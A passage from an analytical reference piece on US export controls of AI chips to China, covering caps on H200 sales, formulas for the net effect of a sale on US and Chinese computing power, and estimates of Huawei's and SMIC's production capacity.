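Some of the evidence that controls work comes from restrictions on chip manufacturing rather than on chip sales. McGuire notes that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip, and had TSMC make it. Huawei fell far behind after it lost access to TSMC. This shows the value of restricting access to factories and equipment, which the United States could keep doing while selling finished chips.

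Controls on chipmaking equipment depend on countries such as Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies lose Chinese business because Washington says the security risk justifies it. Phillips-Robins argues that these countries may be less willing to accept that loss while Nvidia sells advanced chips to China.

McGuire also rejects the idea, central to Ben Thompson's case for selling, that dependence on TSMC protects Taiwan. He thinks Chinese leaders see Taiwan mainly as a historical question, and would decide whether to go to war based on the military balance and the likely American response. They already know a war would be very costly for their economy.

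### What a delay is worth

Supporters of withholding chips can accept the objection that China will get powerful AI eventually and still want to delay it. The ratio of America's computing power to China's can be converted into a rough lag in time. If computing power triples each year, a country with a tenth of America's stock is about 25 months behind. At 8 to 1 it is about 23 months behind, and at 2 to 1 less than 8 months.

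This calculation supports the case for a cap, because reducing the US advantage in computing power from 10:1 to 8:1 would shorten its lead by less than three months. It also shows why supporters of a cap worry about extending the 50% formula. The calculation assumes that China's stock of computing power grows as fast as America's and that only computing power matters. The value of a two-year lead depends on whether the United States uses it, for example to secure its computer systems before China has AI that can attack them.

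Chips already in China reduce the delay. DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the United States tightened its rules in 2023, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan. A recent study described in the Indian Express found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

### Enforcing a cap and keeping it low

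McGuire opposes caps, arguing that no rule can allow sales, protect security and be enforceable at the same time. The January rule relies on promises that officials can hardly verify, such as a Chinese cloud company's promise to keep military users out. CNAS notes that chips can easily be transferred within China and that Chinese law requires companies to help the security services. It adds that the administration can change the rule or approve exports above the cap at any time.

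A cap on the total avoids part of this problem. If all chips in China form one pool, officials need to know only how many there are, not who uses each one, though the number is also hard to know. For 2025 alone, the administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis said about 800,000. Phillips-Robins and Tan also list smuggling and the lifespan of chips among the uncertainties.

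Errors of this size matter because the allowance is the small difference between two large numbers. If the American stock is 20 million H100-equivalents and the lead is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, China has between 1.7 million and 2.2 million. A 9-to-1 rule would permit China a total of 2.2 million, so the correct allowance could be anything from zero to about 550,000 chips. Moolenaar would base the limit on an annual intelligence estimate, but Phillips-Robins and Tan object that one mistake could then distort a whole year's sales, and the chips would stay in use for years. They advise deciding in advance whether selling too many chips or too few would be worse. Someone more worried about Chinese AI than about lost sales would pick a higher ratio.

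In the first year of H200 licensing, BIS approved roughly 879,000 chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). That total is very close to CNAS's estimate of the cap, which suggests that the cap was limiting sales, though the match could be a coincidence. The Straits Times reported that the administration also never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips.

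The checks on buyers look much weaker. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, about 31% of the total. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies. The committee also said that Nvidia had asked to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries. So far, the numerical limit seems to have worked better than the rules about who may buy, as supporters of caps would expect. But one year is a short test, and Beijing's own import limits made most of the approved chips irrelevant.

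### What would change each position

McGuire told ChinaTalk that it would be "a different conversation" if China could meet its own demand for AI chips. He also said the United States would be in good shape with ten times China's output, although he would prefer the largest lead possible. A tenfold lead is close to the one Moolenaar wants to protect, so McGuire's disagreement with the supporters of caps is partly about how much risk to accept and whether any cap would hold.

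If Huawei's output grew tenfold while Nvidia's followed McGuire's forecast, Huawei's would reach 10% to 20% of Nvidia's in 2027. A million H200s would then add about 25% to China's annual supply of computing power, rather than the 250% McGuire expected. In that case, he should concede that withholding the chips would achieve much less, that the controls on equipment and memory had failed to hold Huawei back, and that Huawei had become a plausible exporter. He could still oppose sales if Chinese companies remained short of chips, because each H200 would add to what they had. The best evidence of a shortage would be Chinese buyers continuing to pay far above the normal price for Nvidia's chips.

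If Chinese production were ten times higher, a ratio cap would almost end American sales just as Huawei became a serious competitor and each sale mattered less. In the example above, China's stock would reach 5.9 million H100-equivalents after a year, and a 10-to-1 rule would leave room for only 100,000 H200s. Exports can control the ratio only while China makes few chips of its own. After that, supporters of the cap would have to accept a smaller lead or give up selling.

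The case for withholding would also weaken if Chinese laboratories kept matching American models with far less computing power, or if smuggled and rented chips already met most of their needs. The case for a cap would weaken if officials could not estimate China's stock accurately enough to set one, or if they began licensing Blackwell chips under the 50% formula. IFP estimated that selling the B30A, a Blackwell chip designed for China, would cut America's advantage in new computing power in 2026 from 31 times to less than 4 times.

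## How the net effect of a sale is calculated

When Patel argued that any extra computing power helps China, Jensen Huang asked him to acknowledge that any extra sale helps the American technology industry. Both claims can be true, because Patel was talking about China's computing power and Huang about American business. To decide whether a sale is beneficial, people have to choose what to measure, then estimate how much the sale changes it.

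### What counts as a benefit

Most of the American debate is about the US lead over China in computing power, but people disagree about how large that lead should be. Phillips-Robins and Tan write that before 2022, officials generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. Since then the aim has been the largest lead possible, and the Council on Foreign Relations argues that selling H200s effectively abandons that aim. Phillips-Robins and Tan would accept a fixed ratio of American to Chinese computing power, so they could support a sale that the Council would reject.

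A lead can also mean the difference between the two countries' total computing power. If both totals double, the ratio stays the same and the difference doubles. By either measure, a lead may help a country get further ahead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that more chips make better AI products, which bring in revenue to spend on more research.

China's absolute amount of computing power is a separate concern, and the one that matters most to someone who fears automated hacking.

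Commercial gain is what American companies earn from a sale, including later sales to developers who stay with their chips. Dependence is China's continued need for foreign chips, which Ben Thompson wants to preserve for the sake of peace over Taiwan. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a debate within China about this dependence. One camp would buy the best foreign chips to speed up Chinese AI, while the other puts self-reliance first.

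Finally, an economist might add up the welfare of both countries. The total would include the benefits to Chinese patients and companies that use AI, and the harm to everyone if the chips made a war more likely or more destructive.

Suppose Nvidia sells China some old chips that no American buyer wants. Nvidia earns money, American buyers lose nothing, and more of the world's chips are in use. But China gains computing power, which shrinks America's lead. The effect on China's dependence on American chips is unclear, because the buyers might not have moved to Huawei without the sale.

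### The formulas

The effects on computing power are the easiest to calculate. The two formulas below are this reference's own simplification:

China's net gain = N × (1 − d)

America's loss = N × r × (1 − e) × a × u

Both results are in H100-equivalents, and each H200 counts as one.

- N is the number of chips sold.
- d is the displacement share, the part of the computing power sold to China that replaces power its buyers would have obtained anyway. It applies to China as a whole, so Huawei chips that merely go to a different Chinese company don't count as displaced.
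- r is the computing power forgone per chip, meaning what suppliers could have produced for other buyers with the same inputs. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts it at 1.7 if H200s take memory from Nvidia's newer B200 and nobody can make more of that memory.
- e is the supply response, the part of the order that suppliers meet with added production instead of taking chips from other buyers.
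- a is the share of the freed inputs that would have served American buyers. About 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so 0.75 is a reasonable starting point. It would be lower if the inputs would otherwise have gone into phone chips, for example.
- u is the share of the forgone chips that American buyers could have powered and installed.

For chips already in stock that no American buyer wants, r is near zero, because selling them uses no new inputs. If Americans would have bought some of them, the United States loses one H100-equivalent for each of those chips sold.

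Many arguments about H200 sales are disagreements over one of these numbers. Huang told Patel that Huawei would fill the gap if Nvidia stayed away, which would put d close to 1. IFP thinks Chinese factories can't meet demand and that exports would add to China's supply, which would put d close to 0.

People also disagree about u. Huang says that an energy shortage limits the United States. But according to Stratechery, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that cloud companies had told him they had planned their power supply years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. If the cloud companies are right, u is close to 1.

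### How much of an order added production would meet

A standard textbook method in economics estimates e from two elasticities. The supply elasticity, S, is the percentage by which suppliers increase output when the price rises by 1%. The size of the other buyers' demand elasticity, D, is the percentage by which they cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%.

Suppose a Chinese order equal to x% of the market raises the price by p%. Suppliers then make S × p% more chips, and other buyers give up D × p%. Together these have to fill the order:

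x = S × p + D × p, so p = x / (S + D)

The supply response is the part that comes from suppliers:

e = (S × p) / x = S / (S + D)

With D = 1 and an order equal to 2% of the market, this gives:

| Supply elasticity S | Price rise | Met by added production (e) | Taken from other buyers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 9% | 91% |
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 75% | 25% |

D = 1 is only an illustration. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated short-run price elasticities just above one, but these were for the use of language models, not for chips. Demand for chips could well be less sensitive to price, because chips are only part of the cost of running a model. If D were 0.5, e would rise from 50% to 67% at S = 1, because buyers less willing to give up their chips would push the price higher, which would encourage more production.

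The bigger problem is that the formula assumes prices rise until supply matches demand, and Nvidia doesn't sell that way. Huang told Patel that Nvidia keeps to its set price even if demand "goes through the roof". It never gives chips to the highest bidder, and mostly fills orders in the sequence they arrive. So a Chinese order makes the buyers behind it in the queue wait longer, rather than pricing any of them out.

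When there is a queue, e initially depends on how much spare capacity suppliers have, whatever the value of D. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* found that TSMC's wafer capacity had failed to keep up with AI demand, which suggests that e is close to zero in the short run. Suppliers can respond later because Nvidia gives them forecasts and commits to purchases in advance. Huang says that adding chip or packaging capacity takes two or three years, so e probably rises over several years, provided that suppliers expect the demand to last.

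A queue also affects u. Huang said that Nvidia may serve another customer first if a buyer's data centre isn't ready. The delay does that buyer little harm, but the next American company in the queue might have been ready to use the chips.

### A sale of 500,000 chips

Suppose Nvidia sells China 500,000 H200s. First assume that the chips displace nothing (d = 0), that 75% of the freed inputs would have served American buyers (a = 0.75), and that those buyers could have installed everything they lost (u = 1).

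If Nvidia makes the chips to order and suppliers can't expand, e is 0 and r is 1.7. America then loses 500,000 × 1.7 × 0.75, or 637,500 H100-equivalents. If added production meets half the order, the loss halves. If the chips come from old stock that no American buyer wants, the loss is about zero.

| Change in computing power (H100-equivalents) | New chips, fixed capacity | New chips, half met by expansion | Unwanted old stock |
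| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | +500,000 | +500,000 | +500,000 |
| United States | −637,500 | −318,750 | 0 |
| Other countries | −212,500 | −106,250 | 0 |
| World | −350,000 | +75,000 | +500,000 |

If capacity is fixed, the sale reduces the world's computing power because suppliers use scarce parts on an older, less efficient chip. Even someone who cared equally about American and Chinese users would have a reason to oppose the sale.

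The Institute for Progress concludes that, while supply can't expand, the United States loses more computing power than China gains from each H200 exported. That is true in the first case, but by a fairly small margin. The US loss no longer exceeds China's gain if added production meets more than about 22% of the order, or if American buyers could have installed less than about 78% of the chips they lost. But r would roughly double for work that can use the B200's 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 lacks.

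The old-stock case is realistic for an order of this size, since Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in late 2025. But it assumes that American buyers don't want these chips. If they would have bought a fifth of the 500,000 at the price offered to China, the United States would lose 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Changing d affects only China's side of the calculation. If half the chips replaced computing power that China would have had anyway, its gain would fall to 250,000 in every case. If Huang were completely right and d were 1, China would gain nothing, but with fixed capacity the United States would still lose 637,500. So even if Huawei would fill the gap, a sale would be harmless to American buyers only if the chips came from unwanted stock or added production.

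The formulas omit one offsetting effect. If Chinese companies bought H200s instead of renting or smuggling other American chips, those other chips would become available to someone else, possibly in the United States.

### How the sale compares with a year's output

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 880,000. The 500,000 chips equal about 2% of Nvidia's output but 57% of Huawei's. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei's chips perform below their rated speed in practice, so the sale would probably matter even more to China than the 57% suggests.

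If 75% of Nvidia's output goes to American buyers, they get 17.25 million H100-equivalents, 19.6 times Huawei's production. After the sale, the ratio of American to Chinese supply is 12.0 if capacity is fixed, 12.3 if it expands and 12.5 if the chips come from old stock. The ratio barely differs between the three cases, although their effects on American buyers are very different, because China starts with so little that its gain accounts for nearly all of the change. American buyers would have to lose more than 6 million H100-equivalents for cuts to their supply alone to reduce the ratio to 12.5.

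The result is different if the lead means the difference between the two totals. That difference falls by 1.14 million with fixed capacity, 820,000 with expansion and 500,000 with old stock. With fixed capacity, more than half of the fall comes from America's own loss. The estimate of d therefore matters most to someone who cares about the ratio, while someone who cares about the difference, or about American supply, also needs good estimates of r, e, a and u.

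These ratios cover one year's output from two companies. They leave out chips designed by Google and Amazon, other Chinese chipmakers, and everything already installed. In the earlier example of a cap, with installed stocks of 20 million and 2 million H100-equivalents, selling 500,000 old H200s would lower the lead to 8 to 1. Making and selling 500,000 new ones when manufacturing capacity is fixed would lower it to about 7.7 to 1.

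A ratio cap should therefore be tighter for newly made chips. If each chip sold costs the United States k H100-equivalents, the allowance becomes:

E = (U − R × C) / (R + k)

U and C are the American and Chinese stocks, and R is the minimum ratio between them. If capacity is fixed, k is 1.7 × 0.75, or 1.275. An 8-to-1 rule would allow the sale of about 431,000 newly made H200s, compared with 500,000 if the chips came from unwanted stock.

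The supply response matters more when sales are larger. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) worked through nine scenarios for Nvidia's B30A, varying China's share of the chips and whether suppliers could expand. The formulas reproduce its results with d = 0, r = 1, a = 0.75 and u = 1. (For the B30A, r is 1 because the chip uses half the parts of Nvidia's B300 and has half the performance.)

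| Chips reaching China in 2026 | US advantage if supply expands | US advantage if it can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smuggling only, 4% of planned American output | 11.7 times | 11.2 times |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |

In the most extreme scenario, in which the whole American industry sells to China and supply can't expand, China gets 1.1 times as much new computing power as the United States.

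### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas leave out Nvidia's revenue, which doesn't always rise with sales to China. At the reported price of about $27,000 each, 500,000 H200s would bring in $13.5 billion before the 25% charge. But if the memory supply is fixed, making them means giving up 375,000 B200s. Those lost sales would be worth about $17 billion at the average Blackwell price of about $46,000 estimated by the Institute for Progress (IFP). On those figures, selling existing stock to China would raise Nvidia's revenue, but making new H200s for China would lower it. IFP thinks Nvidia might still shift some production to keep a foothold in the Chinese market. The value of that foothold depends on lock-in, which the formulas also leave out.

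The net effect also depends on how long China's gain and the United States' loss last. A Chinese buyer keeps its H200s, and AI companies have used recent generations of chips to train leading models for about four years on average. An American buyer may only get its chips later. If suppliers caught up after six months, the United States would lose the use of 637,500 H100-equivalents for half a year. If the shortage continued, each delayed order would delay the next, and the loss would last as long as the shortage.

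The value of computing power also depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to transform economies and armies. According to *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, an early 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), if that happens within two or three years, keeping chips from China could limit how widely China can use such AI. If it takes ten years or more, the brief says, China will probably have built its own chip industry, and the main effects of the controls may be lost American revenue and a stronger competitor. ICLE also points out that Taiwan makes ordinary chips for cars and refrigerators, so if the controls made a war there more likely, the possible harm to the United States would go far beyond AI.

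Finally, the formulas give every H100-equivalent the same weight. A few thousand chips planning military operations could matter more than 100,000 recommending videos.

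## How fast Huawei is improving

How much a chip sale adds to China's computing power depends partly on what Huawei could make instead. The computing power Huawei can supply is the speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips, and it is behind Nvidia on both. Its newest chip has about half the rated speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's speed and volume are both rising quickly, but Nvidia is improving too, from a much higher starting point, so Huawei can improve quickly without closing much of the gap.

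### The Ascend 950 against Nvidia's chips

Huawei makes the Ascend 950 in two versions, with the same logic dies but different memory. The 950PR was in mass production early in 2026, and Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of the year.

| Chip | Year | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 3.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 12,000 | 3.2 |
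| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 140,000 | 22.0 |

A B300 has almost seven times the rated speed of an Ascend 950, but its lead is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, which gives Nvidia 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. If $20,000 was the old price, Nvidia now also offers more memory bandwidth per dollar.

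Oddly, the 950 is about a third slower than the 910C, the chip it replaces. McGuire took this as a sign that SMIC was struggling, and suspected that TSMC had illicitly made most or all of the 910C's logic dies. Epoch AI's explanation is similar. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and if defects fall at random, the share of good dies is:

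yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect density, 18% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies, so the smaller die would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. The real yields are secret, but Morgan Stanley expected about 30% for SMIC's AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

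The two versions of the 950 suit different stages of running a model. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the next, called decode, it writes the answer piece by piece and has to read its weights from memory again for each piece. The 950PR's slower memory is good enough for prefill. The 950DT has faster memory for decode, and Huawei also markets it for training.

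Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory in phones, rather than HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. However, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* says that Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which is built on the 950PR, carries 112 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei also calls its memory HBM, but it designs the memory itself and won't say who makes it, so the name may not show what type of memory it is. The type of memory affects every estimate of Huawei's output, because China has plenty of LPDDR and very little HBM.

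### What SMIC can do without EUV

Chip factories print circuits with light. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which can print very fine lines in one step. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints each fine pattern in several steps. The extra steps take time and create more chances for error.

SMIC has got further this way than many people expected. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of a Huawei phone chip made on N+3, SMIC's newest process. It found that the chip packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, and that its finest wires are about 10% closer together than those in Intel's latest laptop chips. But N6 is several generations old, and reaching that density makes SMIC's process more complex, less energy-efficient and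 harder to control. Apple's low-power phone core does 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, though some of that difference comes from Apple's better designs.

Nvidia's Rubin uses a TSMC process with about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 113 million for SMIC's N+3. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until 2030, because SMIC probably can't get past the equivalent of 5 nm before then. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by only about 20%.

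### Larger packages and stacked logic

Huawei nevertheless plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation, so the Ascend 970 of 2028 should be four times as fast as the 950. If N+4 contributes a factor of 1.2, the remaining factor of 3.3 has to come mostly from putting more silicon in each package, through larger dies or more of them. Epoch AI therefore describes Huawei's plans up to 2028 as largely a packaging roadmap. Packages with more dies and memory stacks are more likely to fail in assembly, and each failure wastes more good parts. TSMC is also enlarging its packages, so Nvidia benefits from the same method, and its dies are denser.

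After that, Huawei is relying on LogicFolding, its name for stacking logic dies. Stacking fits more transistors into the same footprint and lets signals take a short vertical path instead of a long route across the die. The layers need a very large number of connections, so Huawei has to use hybrid bonding, which joins tiny copper pads directly, without solder. Chinese companies are strong in packaging, and export controls don't cover most of the bonding tools.

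Huawei is trying LogicFolding on phone chips first. It reports that its 2026 phone chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre, uses 41% less power and can run at a 13% higher clock speed. Huawei measured the power saving and the speed gain at different voltages, so a phone doesn't get both at once.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips. At Epoch AI's illustrative defect rate, about half of two-layer stacks would work if the dies were phone-sized, but only about 1% would if they were 800 square millimetres. Testing the dies before bonding them would avoid some of that loss. Heat would still be a problem, because an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with about 10 for a phone chip. Huawei plans its first folded Ascend, the 990, for 2030. Nvidia should have stacked logic in 2028 with its Feynman generation, which would use a 1.6 nm process. Epoch AI calculates that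 this would give Feynman almost four times as many transistors per square millimetre as the Ascend 970.

### Clusters and software

Huawei is most competitive in its very large linked systems, which it calls SuperPoDs. It plans to follow the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 with a 15,488-chip Atlas 960 in late 2027. In Nvidia's 72-chip system, any chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei can't provide that for thousands of chips, so it connects them in levels: 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and eight pods to a SuperPoD. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. Huawei advertises the speed at which a chip can send data into the network, but the data may reach its destination more slowly.

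How much this matters depends on the model. Many recent models consist of hundreds of smaller networks called experts, only a few of which work on any piece of text. Spreading the experts over many chips leaves each chip with less to store and run. Huawei says 96% of the messages in this arrangement are only two bytes long, so the bandwidth of the links hardly matters. That would suit a SuperPoD well. But Huawei hasn't published the network measurements outsiders would need to check a SuperPoD's performance. The systems also use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work.

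In September 2026 Huawei said it had shipped more than 1,000 systems of linked chips to over 370 customers, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. Huawei didn't say how many chips each system contained.

CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, is a bigger weakness. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Huawei has since made CANN's components largely open source. It also added hardware to the 950 to support the programming style that CUDA uses, even though this takes up space on a die it was trying to shrink.

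Estimates of how many developers use CANN vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives a figure of more than four million, while Huawei's chairman gave a figure of 5,270 monthly active developers. The larger figure may include everyone who has ever registered, so the monthly one is probably a better guide to how many people are finding and fixing problems, though a few hundred good engineers at DeepSeek and Alibaba could matter more than either group.

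Epoch AI thinks Huawei's CANN software could become competitive with Nvidia's CUDA, though it puts CANN years behind for now. Nvidia's software improved because leading AI companies pushed it to its limits and reported what broke. Chinese companies are short of chips, so they have a strong reason to do the same for Huawei.

### How rated speed misleads

Counting Huawei's chips in H100-equivalents probably overstates their performance in practice. On paper a 910C has about 76% of an H100's performance, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found it closer to 60%. Software can make a much larger difference. On one Nvidia system, changing only the program that serves the model raised output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens per second per chip. A developer without the best software for Huawei's Ascend chips could lose far more speed than the specifications suggest.

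Rated speed can make Huawei's chips look worse than they are for work that depends on memory bandwidth. The 950DT has half the H100's arithmetic speed but slightly more memory bandwidth, so it could match or beat an H100 at decode if the software is good. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascends Huawei can make with Chinese HBM in 2026 have about 0.5% of the computing power of Nvidia's output, but 1.4% of its memory bandwidth. Rated speed makes the 950PR look better than it is for this work, because it has half the memory bandwidth of the older 910C.

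Comparisons are also misleading when they mix number formats. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, while Epoch AI rates it at half an H100. The 950PR performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, and the H100 performs about as many on 8-bit numbers. The H100 therefore has twice the TPP, even though the two figures look equal.

Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thinks the effective gap is narrowing because of improvements in packaging, networking and software. He could be right even while the rated gap grows. There isn't yet enough public evidence from real workloads to say how much of the rated gap these improvements offset.

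### Counting the chips of 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's chip production from how much memory Huawei can get, since Epoch considers memory the scarcest part. It divides the memory supply into four sources and assigns each to the chip that can use it.

| Memory | Chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese memory other than HBM | 950PR | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM | 910C | 430,000 | 326,000 |
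| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 866,000 |

The last column counts each 950 as 0.505 of an H100 and each 910C as 0.76, and its total is within 2% of Epoch AI's 880,000 H100 equivalents. Huawei's total is just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents, which come from 5.9 million chips. Even at the edges of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share is no more than 6%.

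The 750,000 is a production target that Tom's Hardware reported, so half of all the chips in the estimate rest on Huawei's own plan.

The stockpile figure takes more work. Before the December 2024 controls on HBM took effect, Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each, mostly from Samsung. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, and that one in five packages fails during assembly. It then subtracts the memory in the chips Huawei had already made, which were 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes and 610,000 910Cs with 128:

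Huawei's share: 13 million × 16 × 0.8 = 166 million gigabytes

Already used: (300,000 × 64 + 610,000 × 128) / 0.8 = 122 million gigabytes

Left for 2026: 45 million gigabytes, enough for 280,000 910Cs after assembly losses

Huawei met some of its HBM needs in 2025 with smuggled supply, which left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, for a total of 430,000.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM from the number of wafers that memory maker CXMT devotes to HBM. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of the output, adds a small amount from another company, XMC, and allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing a chip.

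The estimate of smuggled HBM is the least certain. Two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly smuggled HBM to China. Epoch AI treats any unusual rise in their revenue as smuggled HBM sold at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Smuggling is the smallest of the four sources, so even a large error in this estimate wouldn't change the total much.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This matches Epoch AI's total, but it is another company plan, and Huawei's expected revenue looks low for that many chips. Tom's Hardware put that revenue at about $12 billion for the year, or $8,000 per chip. At $20,000 each, the 320,000 950DTs alone would bring in $6.4 billion, leaving less than $5,000 for each of the other chips. Either the chips are cheaper than Epoch AI thinks, Huawei expected to sell fewer of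 them, or its orders grew after it made the forecast.

Chinese HBM accounts for only 14% of the computing power in the table. About 42% depends on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

### Domestic memory, smuggling and 2030

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) forecasts 30,000 a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI uses these figures and assumes that Huawei's share of the memory falls to 65% by 2028 as other Chinese chipmakers compete for it. Huawei's output would rise from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to around a million in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output, which would be close to 100 million by then.

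This case leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is probably Chinese too. If it is, the chips with Chinese memory come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, or 2% of Nvidia's output, and the HBM-only figure understates how much computing power China can produce without foreign memory. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that later chips would avoid HBM. But in September Huawei split the Ascend 960 into a DT and a PR version. The PR name may mean that Huawei plans to use cheaper memory again, but it isn't proof.

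Smuggling HBM wouldn't close the gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply to it in 2028, its output would reach about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, even at a low price. Epoch AI considers that much smuggling implausible.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 is much rougher and uses generous assumptions. It assumes that China's memory makers will process 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that Huawei will put this memory into the Ascend 980, and that the 980 will be eight times as fast as the 950. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 to 4.5 million chips. That is 12% to 18% of what Nvidia should make in 2028, so Nvidia would be far ahead even if its output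 didn't grow for the next two years. One forecast puts China's memory capacity at only 1.4 million wafers a month, which would reduce Huawei's output to about 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents.

The reason for the gap changes over these years. Epoch AI separates it into how much more usable HBM Nvidia gets, and how much more computing power Nvidia's chips have for each gigabyte:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

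2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China's memory output grows much faster than Nvidia's memory supply, so the gap shrinks from 73 times to 11 times. But Huawei's chips fall further behind Nvidia's in speed, and by 2028 this limits Huawei almost as much as its shortage of memory. Huawei could pair less memory with each unit of computing power, but it would then need more logic dies from SMIC.

### Memory or logic dies

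Analysts disagree about whether Huawei's bigger shortage is of memory or logic dies. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argued in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that it is memory. They thought SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that making millions of Ascend dies would take at most 20,000 of those. They also noted that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but not on lithography machines or TSMC.

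McGuire puts more weight on SMIC, which he thinks is stuck at 7 nm. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate problem for China than chip design. Cambricon, a Huawei competitor, planned to deliver about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

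Nobody outside China seems to know SMIC's capacity for advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reports a plan to increase its 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000, but Patel and colleagues estimated 45,000 at the end of 2025. SMIC ran its factories at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure covers all its products. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* attributes most of the surge in demand to other kinds of chip, such as those that manage power.

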